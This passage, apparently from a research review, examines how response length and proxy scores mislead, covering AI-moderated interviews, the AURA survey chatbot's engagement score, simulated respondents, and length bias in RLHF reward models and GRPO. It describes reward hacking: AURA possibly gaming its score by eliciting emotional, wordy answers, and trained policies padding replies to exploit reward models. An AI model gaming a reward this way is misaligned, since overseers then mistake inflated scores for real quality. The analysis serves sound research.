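Longer interviews can cover more topics or discuss the same topics at greater length. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, distinguished these possibilities in interviews with 317 homeowners about replacing windows and doors. An AI moderator interviewed 139 of them, professional human moderators interviewed 24, and 154 recorded answers to fixed questions. A language model counted how many predefined themes each participant covered (breadth) and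 rated how fully they developed each one (depth).

People spoke about 47% more words to a human moderator than to the AI, but covered fewer themes on three of the four topics:

| Topic | Words, AI | Words, human | Themes, AI | Themes, human | Possible themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product use and feelings | 100 | 412 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Purchase journey | 414 | 414 | 7.29 | 6.08 | 9 |
| Brand awareness | 116 | 274 | 3.32 | 1.79 | 4 |
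| Brand perception | 323 | 304 | 5.88 | 5.12 | 6 |

On brand awareness, the human interviews contained more than twice as many words as the AI interviews but about half as many themes. The extra words did add depth on the first topic, where the human interviews scored 2.96 out of 4 for depth and the AI interviews scored 2.51. The AI moderator was limited to three turns on that topic.

The count of themes may favour the AI. Deng and colleagues derived the themes from the objectives they had given to the moderators, and an AI that works through its objectives will score well. A separate count of customer needs, such as lower energy bills, did not use the list of themes. By that count, 24 AI interviews yielded about 112 distinct needs on average and the 24 human interviews yielded 109, despite the difference in words.

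The AI moderator drew out more words and more themes than fixed questions did. Its advantage in breadth remained on three topics after Deng and colleagues controlled for word count, so longer answers alone did not explain it.

Participants also sounded more energetic when they spoke to a person than when they spoke to the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, a speech model rated their arousal at 0.52 with a person and 0.36 with the AI. The extra energy did not come with wider coverage either, although the model measured tone of voice, not emotional vocabulary.

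### Whether longer interviews predict what people do

Another way to test how informative a transcript is is to see whether it helps a model predict the person's responses to something new. Deng and colleagues gave a language model each participant's interview and other survey answers and asked it to predict that person's reactions to advertisements and marketing claims. The AI-moderated interviews were 56% longer than the fixed-question ones and covered more themes, but they did not improve the predictions. Accuracy on ratings was 0.743 with the AI-moderated interviews and 0.742 with the fixed-question ones.

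In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcripts. The rank correlation between transcript length and prediction accuracy was 0.07 (p = 0.60).

With only 46 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.35, so a modest relationship is still possible. Length also had little opportunity to affect accuracy, because the transcripts barely improved it. GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full transcript and 0.392 with no information about the person, while always choosing the other participants' most common answer scored 0.407.

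Su and colleagues used a second model to search each transcript for evidence about 17 of the dilemmas, without showing it the answers or the predictions. Longer transcripts contained evidence about more of the dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.51. But people with more evidence in their transcripts were no easier to predict. Someone can talk at length about valuing loyalty, for example, without revealing whether they would report a friend. Even when the evidence favoured an option, the person chose it only 35% of the time.

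The interviews were more useful for identifying personality. Adding the follow-up questions and answers raised GPT-5's success at identifying a participant's self-reported Myers–Briggs type within two guesses from 33% to 54%, but made almost no difference to the predicted choices. How informative a text is depends on what the reader wants to know, which a word count doesn't take into account.

### Comparing texts of equal length

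Removing length from a measure does not make it a measure of relevance. Liu and Yu (2025), in *MimiTalk*, compared 121 interviews by an AI system with 1,271 human interviews from MediaSum, a collection of broadcast transcripts. They used entropy, which depends on how varied a text's tokens are:

entropy = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token)

Here p is a token's share of the text, not its frequency in English. Repeating a sentence of ten different words doubles the total surprisal but leaves the entropy at 3.3 bits. Longer texts can still have higher entropy, because the entropy of a text with N tokens cannot exceed log₂ N. Liu and Yu therefore cut all the transcripts to the length of the shortest.

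After this cut, people's answers to the AI had an average entropy of 7.10 bits, compared with 6.91 for answers to human interviewers. But the interviews also differed in original length and topic. When Liu and Yu matched them on total length, number of sentences and topic, AI interviewing instead lowered the entropy of answers by 0.24 bits.

Liu and Yu treat higher entropy as a sign of richer information, yet they interpret this decrease as a sign of more focused answers. Either interpretation could be right, since a low-entropy answer may stick to the question or repeat itself, and a high-entropy answer may be detailed or wander. Shuffling an answer's words would not change its entropy. Comparing answers of equal length removes one source of error, but someone still has to check whether the answers are relevant.

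### Why the correlations may not survive a reward

The participants in these studies had little reason to pad their answers. The game players received their reward for finishing the survey, however much they wrote, and Deng and colleagues paid a fixed amount per interview. The correlations therefore describe how answers differ when people choose how much to say. A bonus for each word could encourage padding and lower the coefficient for length to zero or below.

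A quality can matter even if its coefficient is near zero. The responses that Ivey and colleagues studied came from people talking to human researchers, who could ask them to explain anything confusing. Clarity may have predicted little because most responses were clear enough to use. If a chatbot drew out much less clear answers, their clarity would fall below the range that Ivey and colleagues observed.

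Strong predictors can also fail when a system is trained to maximise them. Ivey and colleagues suggest that their measures could serve as a reinforcement learning objective for training AI interviewers, but their data support using relevance to assess responses that nobody has optimised for the judge. A chatbot trained on the score might learn to raise it by putting the research question's wording into its own questions, so that people repeat it in their replies. If the judge also underrates short replies, the chatbot could raise the score further by asking for full sentences, which would turn "No, not really" into a longer answer with the same content.

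## A simulated-user experiment: a survey chatbot rewarded for length, disclosure and emotion

AURA, the campus-survey chatbot that Tang and Shang introduced in October 2025, chooses its questions to raise a score. Three quarters of the available points are for length, first-person pronouns and emotional words, so these features become targets. Tang and Shang tested AURA on a language model playing students. The score rose and the chatbot asked for specifics much less often, but they did not separately measure whether a university would learn more from the answers.

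### From TigerGPT to AURA

AURA grew out of an earlier chatbot at the University of Missouri, which Tang, Chen and Shang (2025) describe in *TigerGPT*. The earlier chatbot was designed to make people comfortable and keep them talking. It addresses them by name, puts its questions in bold, responds to distress with sympathetic phrases and emojis, and asks for more when an answer seems too short. Of the 21 undergraduates who tried it and filled in a questionnaire, about 81% were at least somewhat satisfied, and about half preferred it to a conventional survey.

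TigerGPT's public survey link produced 96 usable conversations between October 2024 and February 2025. The median conversation had 2.5 exchanges, and 29% ended after one. Of the 467 answers, 88.7% named no entity, time or place. Tang and Shang concluded that a fixed questioning strategy could not suit everyone and designed AURA to adapt to each person.

### What the score pays for

AURA's composite score, LSDE, runs from 0 to 1:

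Q = 0.20L + 0.20D + 0.35E + 0.25S

L is the number of words divided by 29, and D is the number of first-person pronouns divided by three, both capped at 1. E is the absolute value of VADER's overall score. S is the share of three kinds of detail (entities, times and places) that GPT-4o finds in the answer, so naming a second place does not raise S.

The two students from the opening example show how the weights work. Suppose GPT-4o finds all three kinds of detail in the answer about the tutoring centre and none in the angry one:

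| Component | "The tutoring centre closes at five..." | "I hated it..." |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-disclosure | 0 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0 | 0.33 |
| Specificity | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Q** | **0.33** | **0.73** |

The angry answer has 31 words and six pronouns, but it would score the same with 29 words and three pronouns. Its emotion score is about 0.95. If GPT-4o counted "my whole term" as a time, Q would rise to 0.82.

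AURA classes a score of 0.6 or more as high engagement. An answer with no detail can reach 0.75, but a neutral, impersonal answer can score at most 0.45, however long and detailed it is. A calm report that names the office, the date and the building therefore cannot count as highly engaged.

Emotional words are also the cheapest way to gain points. VADER adds up the ratings of the emotional words in a text, with some adjustments for grammar and emphasis, and converts the total x into a score between −1 and 1:

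VADER score = x ÷ √(x² + 15)

Adding one "horrible" (rated −2.5) to a neutral answer gives it a VADER score of −0.54 and raises Q by 0.19. Naming both a time and a place raises Q by 0.17. One pronoun raises Q by 0.07, nearly as much as naming a place.

Mixed opinions score low on E. The positive and negative ratings in "great lectures, horrible labs" almost cancel, so its E is only 0.15. "Horrible labs" alone gets 0.54, although it gives the university less information.

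Tang and Shang gave length and disclosure weights of 0.20 each because the two overlap. They gave emotion the largest weight because they consider it central to engagement and because it varied widely in their data, and specificity a moderate weight because it was rare. Their stated reasons mostly concern how the features vary and overlap, rather than how much a reader learns from each one. Their validation also relied on variation, showing that the scores of the 467 answers covered the whole range from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.328, but a word count would also separate short answers from long ones. The formula has no term for relevance to what the university wants to know, although relevance was the strongest predictor of useful responses in the interviews that Ivey and colleagues studied.

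Specificity contributed far less to the average score than its weight would allow. About 10% of the answers contained one kind of detail, 1% contained two and 0.2% contained all three, so specificity added about 0.011 to the average score of 0.328, or roughly 3%.

### Length enters the score more than once

Tang and Shang count pronouns to keep disclosure from depending mechanically on length, and they attribute the correlation of 0.856 between the disclosure and length scores to the use of percentages. But a percentage that falls as answers get longer would lower the correlation. The figure also comes from a table of the scores that AURA uses, which are already based on counts, so counting did not avoid the overlap.

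The caps of 29 words and three pronouns help explain why. They work out to about one pronoun for every ten words, and at that rate the length and disclosure scores rise together until both reach 1. For example, a ten-word answer with one pronoun scores 0.34 for length and 0.33 for disclosure. The two scores mostly measure the same thing, but their combined weight of 0.40 is larger than the weight on emotion.

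Emotion also correlated with length, at 0.66. Longer texts have room for more emotional words, and VADER's total grows as they accumulate. Tang and colleagues ran VADER on reports that 17 students wrote after trying TigerGPT. The average overall score was 0.93, close to the maximum, even though some students complained about slow responses and a narrow choice of topics, and VADER classed about 74% of the text as neutral. Five uses of "good" are enough for a score of 0.93 if nothing offsets them. A long report can easily contain five mildly positive words without expressing any strong feeling, but AURA's formula would still treat it as intensely emotional.

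### How AURA chooses its next question

After each answer, AURA places the respondent in one of five states. A score below 0.3 is low, a score from 0.3 up to 0.6 is medium, and anything above that is high. The low and high groups each have an "improving" state, for scores that have just risen by more than 0.05, and a "stable" state for everything else. "Stable" therefore includes falling scores, so someone who drops from 0.9 to 0.2 enters the same state as someone who has given one-word answers throughout.

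AURA then picks one of five question types, and GPT-4o-mini writes the question:

- Specification asks for specific examples with contextual details.
- Elaboration asks for a deeper explanation of reasoning or feelings.
- A topic probe moves to a related part of campus life.
- Validation acknowledges what the person said in fewer than 20 words.
- Continuation is a prompt of five to ten words that keeps the conversation going.

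It takes the type with the highest estimated value in the current state, except for the 30% of choices that it makes at random from all five, and its reward is the change in Q. Before a conversation starts, the estimates come from 371 pairs of consecutive answers to TigerGPT:

initial value = share of cases in which Q rose × average rise in those cases

For example, 20 topic probes followed answers in the "low, stable" state. Q rose after 16 of them, by an average of 0.38, so the initial value is 0.80 × 0.38, or about 0.305.

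This formula leaves out losses. Suppose one type of question raises Q by 0.2 half the time and lowers it by 0.4 the other half. On average it lowers Q by 0.1, but its initial value is +0.1. A type that always raises Q by 0.05 gets an initial value of 0.05, so AURA starts by choosing the harmful type. The omission matters most when scores are medium or high, because a score near zero has little room to fall.

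Tang (2026), in *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the full table of initial values. The number of observations is in brackets:

| State | Specification | Elaboration | Topic probe | Validation | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, improving | 0.058 (15) | 0.047 (9) | 0.032 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Low, stable | 0.288 (112) | 0.170 (27) | 0.305 (20) | 0.348 (4) | 0.476 (1) |
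| Medium | 0.071 (66) | 0.073 (28) | 0.039 (22) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| High, improving | 0.004 (33) | 0.020 (14) | 0.000 (4) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| High, stable | 0.040 (9) | 0.083 (1) | 0.028 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Six of the 25 values are based on one to four observations, and eight are based on none. In two states, AURA's first choice depends on a single exchange with TigerGPT. AURA prefers continuation for every persistently low scorer because one person's low score jumped after a continuation prompt. In the medium state, elaboration leads specification by just 0.002.

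AURA can correct these values during the conversation:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (change in Q − old value)

Losses do count here, so if the harmful type in the example above lowers Q by 0.4 on its first use, its value drops from 0.10 to −0.05. But a conversation of 15 exchanges allows at most 14 such corrections across 25 values, and the chatbot starts again from the one-sided table with every new respondent.

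### What happened in 80 simulated conversations

Tang and Shang compared three versions of AURA with a baseline that chose question types at TigerGPT's old frequencies, whatever the respondent had written. The versions differed in how often they chose at random. GPT-4o-mini played the respondents, using four student profiles, and each condition had 20 conversations of 15 exchanges. The results were:

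| Condition | First answer | Final answer | Change | p-value for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.471 | 0.465 | −0.006 | |
| AURA, 15% random | 0.451 | 0.538 | +0.087 | 0.078 |
| AURA, 30% random | 0.512 | 0.582 | +0.070 | 0.044 |
| AURA, random share falling from 40% to 5% | 0.483 | 0.517 | +0.034 | 0.345 |

Tang and Shang recommend the 30% version, the only one whose change differed significantly from the baseline's. The 15% version gained more on average, but its results varied more between conversations.

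The evidence for the recommended version is weak. Its p-value of 0.044 is not corrected for the three comparisons, and the simplest correction would require a value below about 0.017. The difference between the final scores, 0.582 and 0.465, has a p-value of 0.005 and would meet that threshold. But 0.041 of that 0.117 gap was already present in the first answers, before AURA had any score to respond to. The remaining 0.076 is the gain that has the p-value of 0.044. The abstract of Tang's dissertation instead pairs this p-value with a gain of 0.12.

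The gain also does not look like steady learning. Tang and Shang report how much Q changed within the first, middle and last five exchanges. These changes sum to +0.080 for the recommended version and +0.089 for the baseline. If the same conversations were used in both calculations, AURA's whole advantage arose at the two of the 14 steps that these sums omit, between the fifth and sixth answers and between the tenth and eleventh. Random variation in single answers could easily produce this pattern.

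The sample was also small. Tang and Shang say that 20 conversations per condition gave them more than an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.65 standard deviations. By the usual calculation, the chance is about 50%, and reaching 80% would take nearly 40 conversations per condition. The conversations were also not fully independent, since each profile appeared five times in every condition.

### Why the chatbot asked for fewer specifics

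In the recommended version, specification fell from 58.5% of the chatbot's turns to 22.2%, a drop of 62% (the paper's abstract gives 63%). Elaboration rose from 27.4% to 48.1%, and validation from 0.8% to 7.9%, about tenfold. Tang and Shang interpret these shifts as the discovery of better questioning strategies. They argue that random exploration cannot explain the shifts, because the shifts were consistent across the three versions and agree with communication theory.

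For validation, random exploration explains nearly all of the rise. AURA's random choices include each of the five types equally often, so a version that chooses randomly 30% of the time will use validation in 6% of its turns even if it never learns to prefer it. The same calculation works for the other versions:

| AURA version | Validation expected from random choices | Validation observed |
|---|---|---|
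| 15% random | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 30% random | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Falling from 40% to 5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

In the recommended version, the excess over 6% amounts to about six turns out of 300, which could easily be chance.

The shift from specification to elaboration is too large to come from the random choices alone, but much of it came from the initial table, where elaboration starts with the highest value in three of the five states. Tang and Shang suggest that these initial values, rather than learning, explain why all three versions used elaboration about half the time.

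The experiment had no comparison that could separate the effect of learning from the effect of changing the mix of questions. One such comparison would be a chatbot that chose at random, which would use specification in 20% of its turns, a drop of 66% from the baseline. Another would be a chatbot that kept AURA's initial values and never updated them. If either had done as well as AURA, adapting to the individual would have added nothing.

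The move away from specification is still what one would expect from a policy that games the score. Requests for specifics mainly target the S component, where each kind of detail earns 0.08. AURA's instructions for elaboration mention feelings, and a respondent who explains a feeling will usually write more and use more pronouns and emotional words, which raises all three other components. The initial values can therefore favour elaboration without anyone intending it.

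There is also an innocent explanation. TigerGPT had asked for specifics in 62% of its questions, yet only 11% of the answers contained any of the details that AURA counts. Some of these questions were hardly requests for specifics. Tang and Shang's example of the category is "Could you share how satisfied you are with your academic program and why?" Replacing questions like this with requests to explain further might lose the university little detail, or even bring in more.

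### The case for validating remarks

Tang and Shang defend validation on the grounds that people disclose more when they feel safe, not as a way to collect emotional words. They cite research that links disclosure to trust and describes how interviewers build rapport before sensitive questions. For instance, a faculty member who has experienced discrimination may want acknowledgement before going into detail. A validating remark also requires no answer from someone who is tired of questions.

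This could plausibly lead to better information. If the faculty member later names the department and describes what happened, the university learns something it could not have learned by pressing for details at once. That answer would probably also contain more pronouns and emotional words, so the higher score would reflect a real improvement. Ivey and colleagues found that less useful responses tended to follow supportive remarks, but that finding covers only the next response, so it does not rule this out.

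AURA has the same limitation, because it credits each question only with the change in Q at the next answer. The theory behind validation predicts a delayed benefit, which this learning rule cannot detect. If a validating remark builds trust that leads to a detailed account three exchanges later, AURA credits whatever question came just before the account.

The experiment also does not compare conversations with and without sympathy. About 65% of TigerGPT's questions had more than one purpose, and Tang and Shang classified each by its main one. A single turn could combine validation with a request for specifics by thanking the person for an answer and then asking for an example. TigerGPT's validation rate of 0.9% therefore counts only turns that were mainly acknowledgement, and the chatbot thanked people far more often than that. A chatbot can acknowledge a bad experience and ask where it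 happened in the same turn, so a university does not have to choose between rapport and detail.

### One score as both reward and outcome

The reward and the main outcome in this experiment are the same quantity. Adding up the rewards over a conversation cancels every score except the first and the last:

(Q₂ − Q₁) + (Q₃ − Q₂) + ... + (Q₁₅ − Q₁₄) = Q₁₅ − Q₁

Tang and Shang used this final difference to measure improvement. A positive result shows that AURA raised the number it was built to raise, but it would look the same whether respondents gave more useful answers or only wordier and more emotional ones.

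Scores for the four components would help to tell these cases apart, but neither the paper nor the dissertation reports them. Below the caps, any one of the following would account for the whole difference of 0.117 between the average final scores:

- 17 more words per answer
- 1.8 more first-person pronouns per answer
- an emotion score 0.33 higher
- 1.4 more kinds of detail per answer

Only the last would be direct evidence of more concrete content, and someone would still need to check that the details were relevant. For example, "on Tuesday I met Sam at the library" includes a person, a time and a place but no information about academic support.

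The results are therefore consistent with proxy gaming but don't prove it. To prove it, researchers would have to show that Q rose while a separate measure of informativeness stayed flat or fell. For example, they could ask administrators to rate the answers without telling them which chatbot had collected each one.

In the dissertation, Tang calls LSDE a proxy for response quality that may "encode stylistic biases", and recommends checking whether it treats groups of people differently. Tang also credits AURA with making answers more specific and deeper, but supporting that claim would require the missing component scores. Universities may well lack specific answers. Tang used the language model Grok 3 to summarise 108 conversations with a newer version of TigerGPT, and the summary described many replies about unfair treatment as vague.

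In Tang's plan for combining these tools, a summary of response quality, mainly from AURA, could also prompt the system to pass a conversation to other programs that look for signs of depression or anxiety. If AURA had favoured questions that draw out emotional language, those programs might wrongly classify that language as a sign of distress.

### What simulated respondents can show

Tang and Shang used simulated students so that every version of the chatbot would face the same four profiles and other researchers could reproduce the test. A simulation is a reasonable way to check that the software works and that its choices respond to the reward, but it is much weaker evidence of how people will respond.

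Even with TigerGPT's old mix of question types, the simulated students' answers averaged 0.513, compared with 0.328 for real users' answers. The simulated average was close to the 75th percentile of real answers (0.520). The profiles may have contributed, because the psychology student's called for high emotional expressiveness and the English student's for elaborate responses, both of which LSDE rewards.

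Other studies of simulated users have found similar differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models did not always make more realistic users. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists verbosity and drifting out of role among the known faults of simulated users. Verbosity is a particular problem when word count is part of the outcome measure.

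Cooperation matters because a real respondent can leave. Half of the conversations with TigerGPT ended within two or three exchanges, whereas the test of AURA assumed 15. A person who has to explain their feelings repeatedly may close the window, and the university gets no further answers. Nothing would lead GPT-4o-mini, the simulated respondent, to quit in this way, and the final score could not have reflected the missing answers.

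It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result. Real people's low scores leave more room for improvement, so AURA might achieve a larger gain with them. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulations underestimated how well AI agents did on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also a poorer substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for other groups. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found both similarities and significant differences between people and simulated users in nearly identical conversations. All of these studies concern tasks such as shopping, in which the user wants something from the system. A survey chatbot instead collects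 information from the user, so a simulator's tendency to cooperate may distort the results even more.

Uniform respondents also make an effect look larger relative to the variation between conversations. The final scores in AURA's test had standard deviations of about 0.10 to 0.14, so the gap of 0.117 is almost one standard deviation. The real answers to TigerGPT had a standard deviation of 0.276, which makes the same gap only 0.42 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take nearly 90 people in each group.

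## Training experiments on length

A language model in training can lengthen its own replies, unlike a survey chatbot such as AURA. Researchers had noticed since 2020 that replies grew longer during reinforcement learning from human feedback, and most dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the training's apparent success came from length alone.

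### Comparing replies of similar length

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair and was given an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for one of them, so nobody had to judge which was better. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a KL penalty.

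Both reward and length rose in all three settings. To separate them, the researchers sorted replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band:

gain not due to length = average of the gains within bands, weighted by the number of replies in each band

The average reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among replies of similar length. Length accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

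The WebGPT figure is based on few replies of similar length, because training raised the average from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, replies averaged 120 tokens, and length still accounted for 85% of a much smaller gain. The figure for Stack is lower partly because replies already averaged 203 tokens before training and the limit was 256.

These percentages describe the reward model's score, which may differ from quality. If longer replies also contained more relevant information, this method would attribute the improvement to length.

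### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

A reply of the target length scores 1, and a reply half as long scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Twelve simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's replies to 500 prompts:

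| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Average tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

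For the "longest of eight" rows, the researchers did no training and simply sampled eight replies from the starting model and kept the longest.

A difference of one or two points on 500 prompts could easily be chance. The learned reward models were trained on between about 20,000 and 100,000 comparisons, yet these judges could not distinguish the benefit of those models from that of a length formula.

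The judges may favour long replies, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but this preference cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight replies was longer than the typical reply from the length-trained model but won less often. Removing the KL penalty also lengthened replies, to 167 and 163 tokens, and lowered their win rates to 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target by being more descriptive.

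In their examples, some of the added length is useful and some is useless. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training with the learned reward, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for most of a paragraph. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a paragraph and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

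### From a slight preference to a strong one

Raters mildly preferred longer replies in all three datasets, probably in part because some of those replies were better. A rule that always picks the longer reply agrees with 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when a reward model scored eight replies to the same prompt, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

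Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how confidently each reward model separated the two replies in every training pair. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. The few confident predictions usually favoured the longer reply, and when they were wrong, the model had mostly picked a longer reply that was labelled worse. They conclude that reward models have difficulty learning subtler qualities from most comparisons and rely too much on a small number of easy ones, where length works as a shortcut. An excess of longer winners in the data cannot be the only cause, because on RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones.

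Reinforcement learning can then amplify the shortcut. These reward models convert a difference in score into a probability of preference:

P(longer reply preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−difference in score))

Suppose a reward model learned only that raters prefer the longer of two WebGPT answers 55.7% of the time. It would score the longer answer ln(0.557 ÷ 0.443), or about 0.23, higher than the shorter one. The KL penalty in these experiments had a strength of 0.04, so by the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, this difference would multiply the longer answer's relative probability by exp(0.23 ÷ 0.04), or roughly 300. A slight preference among raters could thus have a very large effect on the policy. Actual training stops well short of that optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

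Another experiment supports the view that the reward causes the lengthening. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless. Training a policy against this model did not lengthen replies. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, did lengthen them in all three original settings, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. A policy can therefore learn to favour length directly from the preference data.

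### Length bias in newer reward models

Singhal and colleagues used models from 2023, but length bias still concerns researchers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. It measures the correlation between reward and length separately for each prompt, because best-of-n selection compares only replies to the same prompt. A correction can remove the correlation across a large mixed collection of texts and still leave it among replies to a single prompt.

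A learned score can also be biased toward short answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a learned score for answers to mathematical problems. The score averaged 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers and 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of that difference was justified, since accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14. But among answers to the same problem that were all right or all wrong, the score still had a correlation of −0.43 with length. Training on this score shortened the policy's answers by 35.2% without any correction and lengthened them by 33.6% with the strongest correction tested. The range of possible biases has therefore changed since 2023, because training on a learned score can lead to brevity as readily as padding, depending on which answers were good in the score's training data.

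### Why long wrong answers can be cheap

Replies can also grow when the reward has no length bias. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, wrote longer and longer answers during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found another possible cause in GRPO, the algorithm used to train the model.

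In this kind of training, a program typically checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, as described earlier, and then averages the loss over the tokens in each answer. Each token therefore receives

weight per token = answer's advantage ÷ number of tokens in the answer

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, dividing the advantage by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as much, even though both answers are equally wrong.

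Suppose both wrong answers begin with the same 99 tokens, after which the short one ends and the long one continues. At that point, training penalises the end marker with a weight of 0.01 and the continuation with a weight of 0.001. Continuing becomes more likely relative to stopping, so later wrong answers tend to be longer. For right answers the signs reverse, and training favours short ones.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. The wrong answers then have an advantage of −0.5, and the algorithm divides every token's weight by the same constant. With a constant of 1,000, the comparison is:

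| Wrong answer | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole answer | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.0005 | −0.5 |

The constant scales the whole update but does not change the relative weight of the two answers. Under Dr. GRPO, stopping at token 100 and continuing past it carry the same weight.

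Liu and colleagues tested GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. At first, reward and answer length rose together under both methods. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

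*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler form of fine-tuning. Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones. However, the bias may matter more for length than for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used Dr. GRPO to repeat its comparison of learning from right and wrong answers, and found the same pattern in performance.

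Liu and colleagues found the division by length outside GRPO, in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, even though PPO's published formula does not contain it. One of these programs was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have added to the growth in reply length they measured. It is unlikely to explain most of that growth, because the harmlessness reward did not lengthen replies.

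### Other ways to average the loss

*Cliff* (2026) disputes that GRPO encourages padding. It adds up advantage times length over a group of answers and shows that the total is positive only when right answers are longer than wrong ones. If the two right answers in the example above have 300 tokens each, the total is 600 − 1,100 = −500, so GRPO should encourage shorter answers.

This calculation gives each token its answer's full advantage, as in a loss that counts all tokens equally. If each answer is instead divided by its length, its tokens add up to +1 or −1 however long it is. The group's total is then always zero, so you can't tell from it that stopping and continuing have different weights. *Cliff* and Liu and colleagues therefore use the same name for different training rules.

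*Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting all tokens equally weights right and wrong answers by their average lengths. If the wrong answers average 550 tokens and the right ones 300, the wrong answers have 1.8 times as much influence on the update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

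Zeng and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematical problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, averaging within each answer gave higher final accuracy than averaging over all tokens on both sets (44.8% against 43.6%, and 46.1% against 43.5%). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over all tokens gave slightly higher peak accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to how much answer lengths vary and how much right and wrong answers differ in length. Their own method averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each group by its number of answers. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

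In extreme cases, dividing by length can make a model worse at its task. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) analyses a related method that samples one answer per prompt and compares rewards across prompts. In one example, a policy succeeds in one step 10% of the time, succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time, and fails in 100 steps the remaining 10%. The expected update favours the one-step success so strongly that the 100-step success loses more probability than the one-step success gains, and failure becomes more likely. With these probabilities, this happens only when the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success. In another of Schwab's examples, the method lost reward at first but later overtook the version without the division.

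### Search queries that hedged

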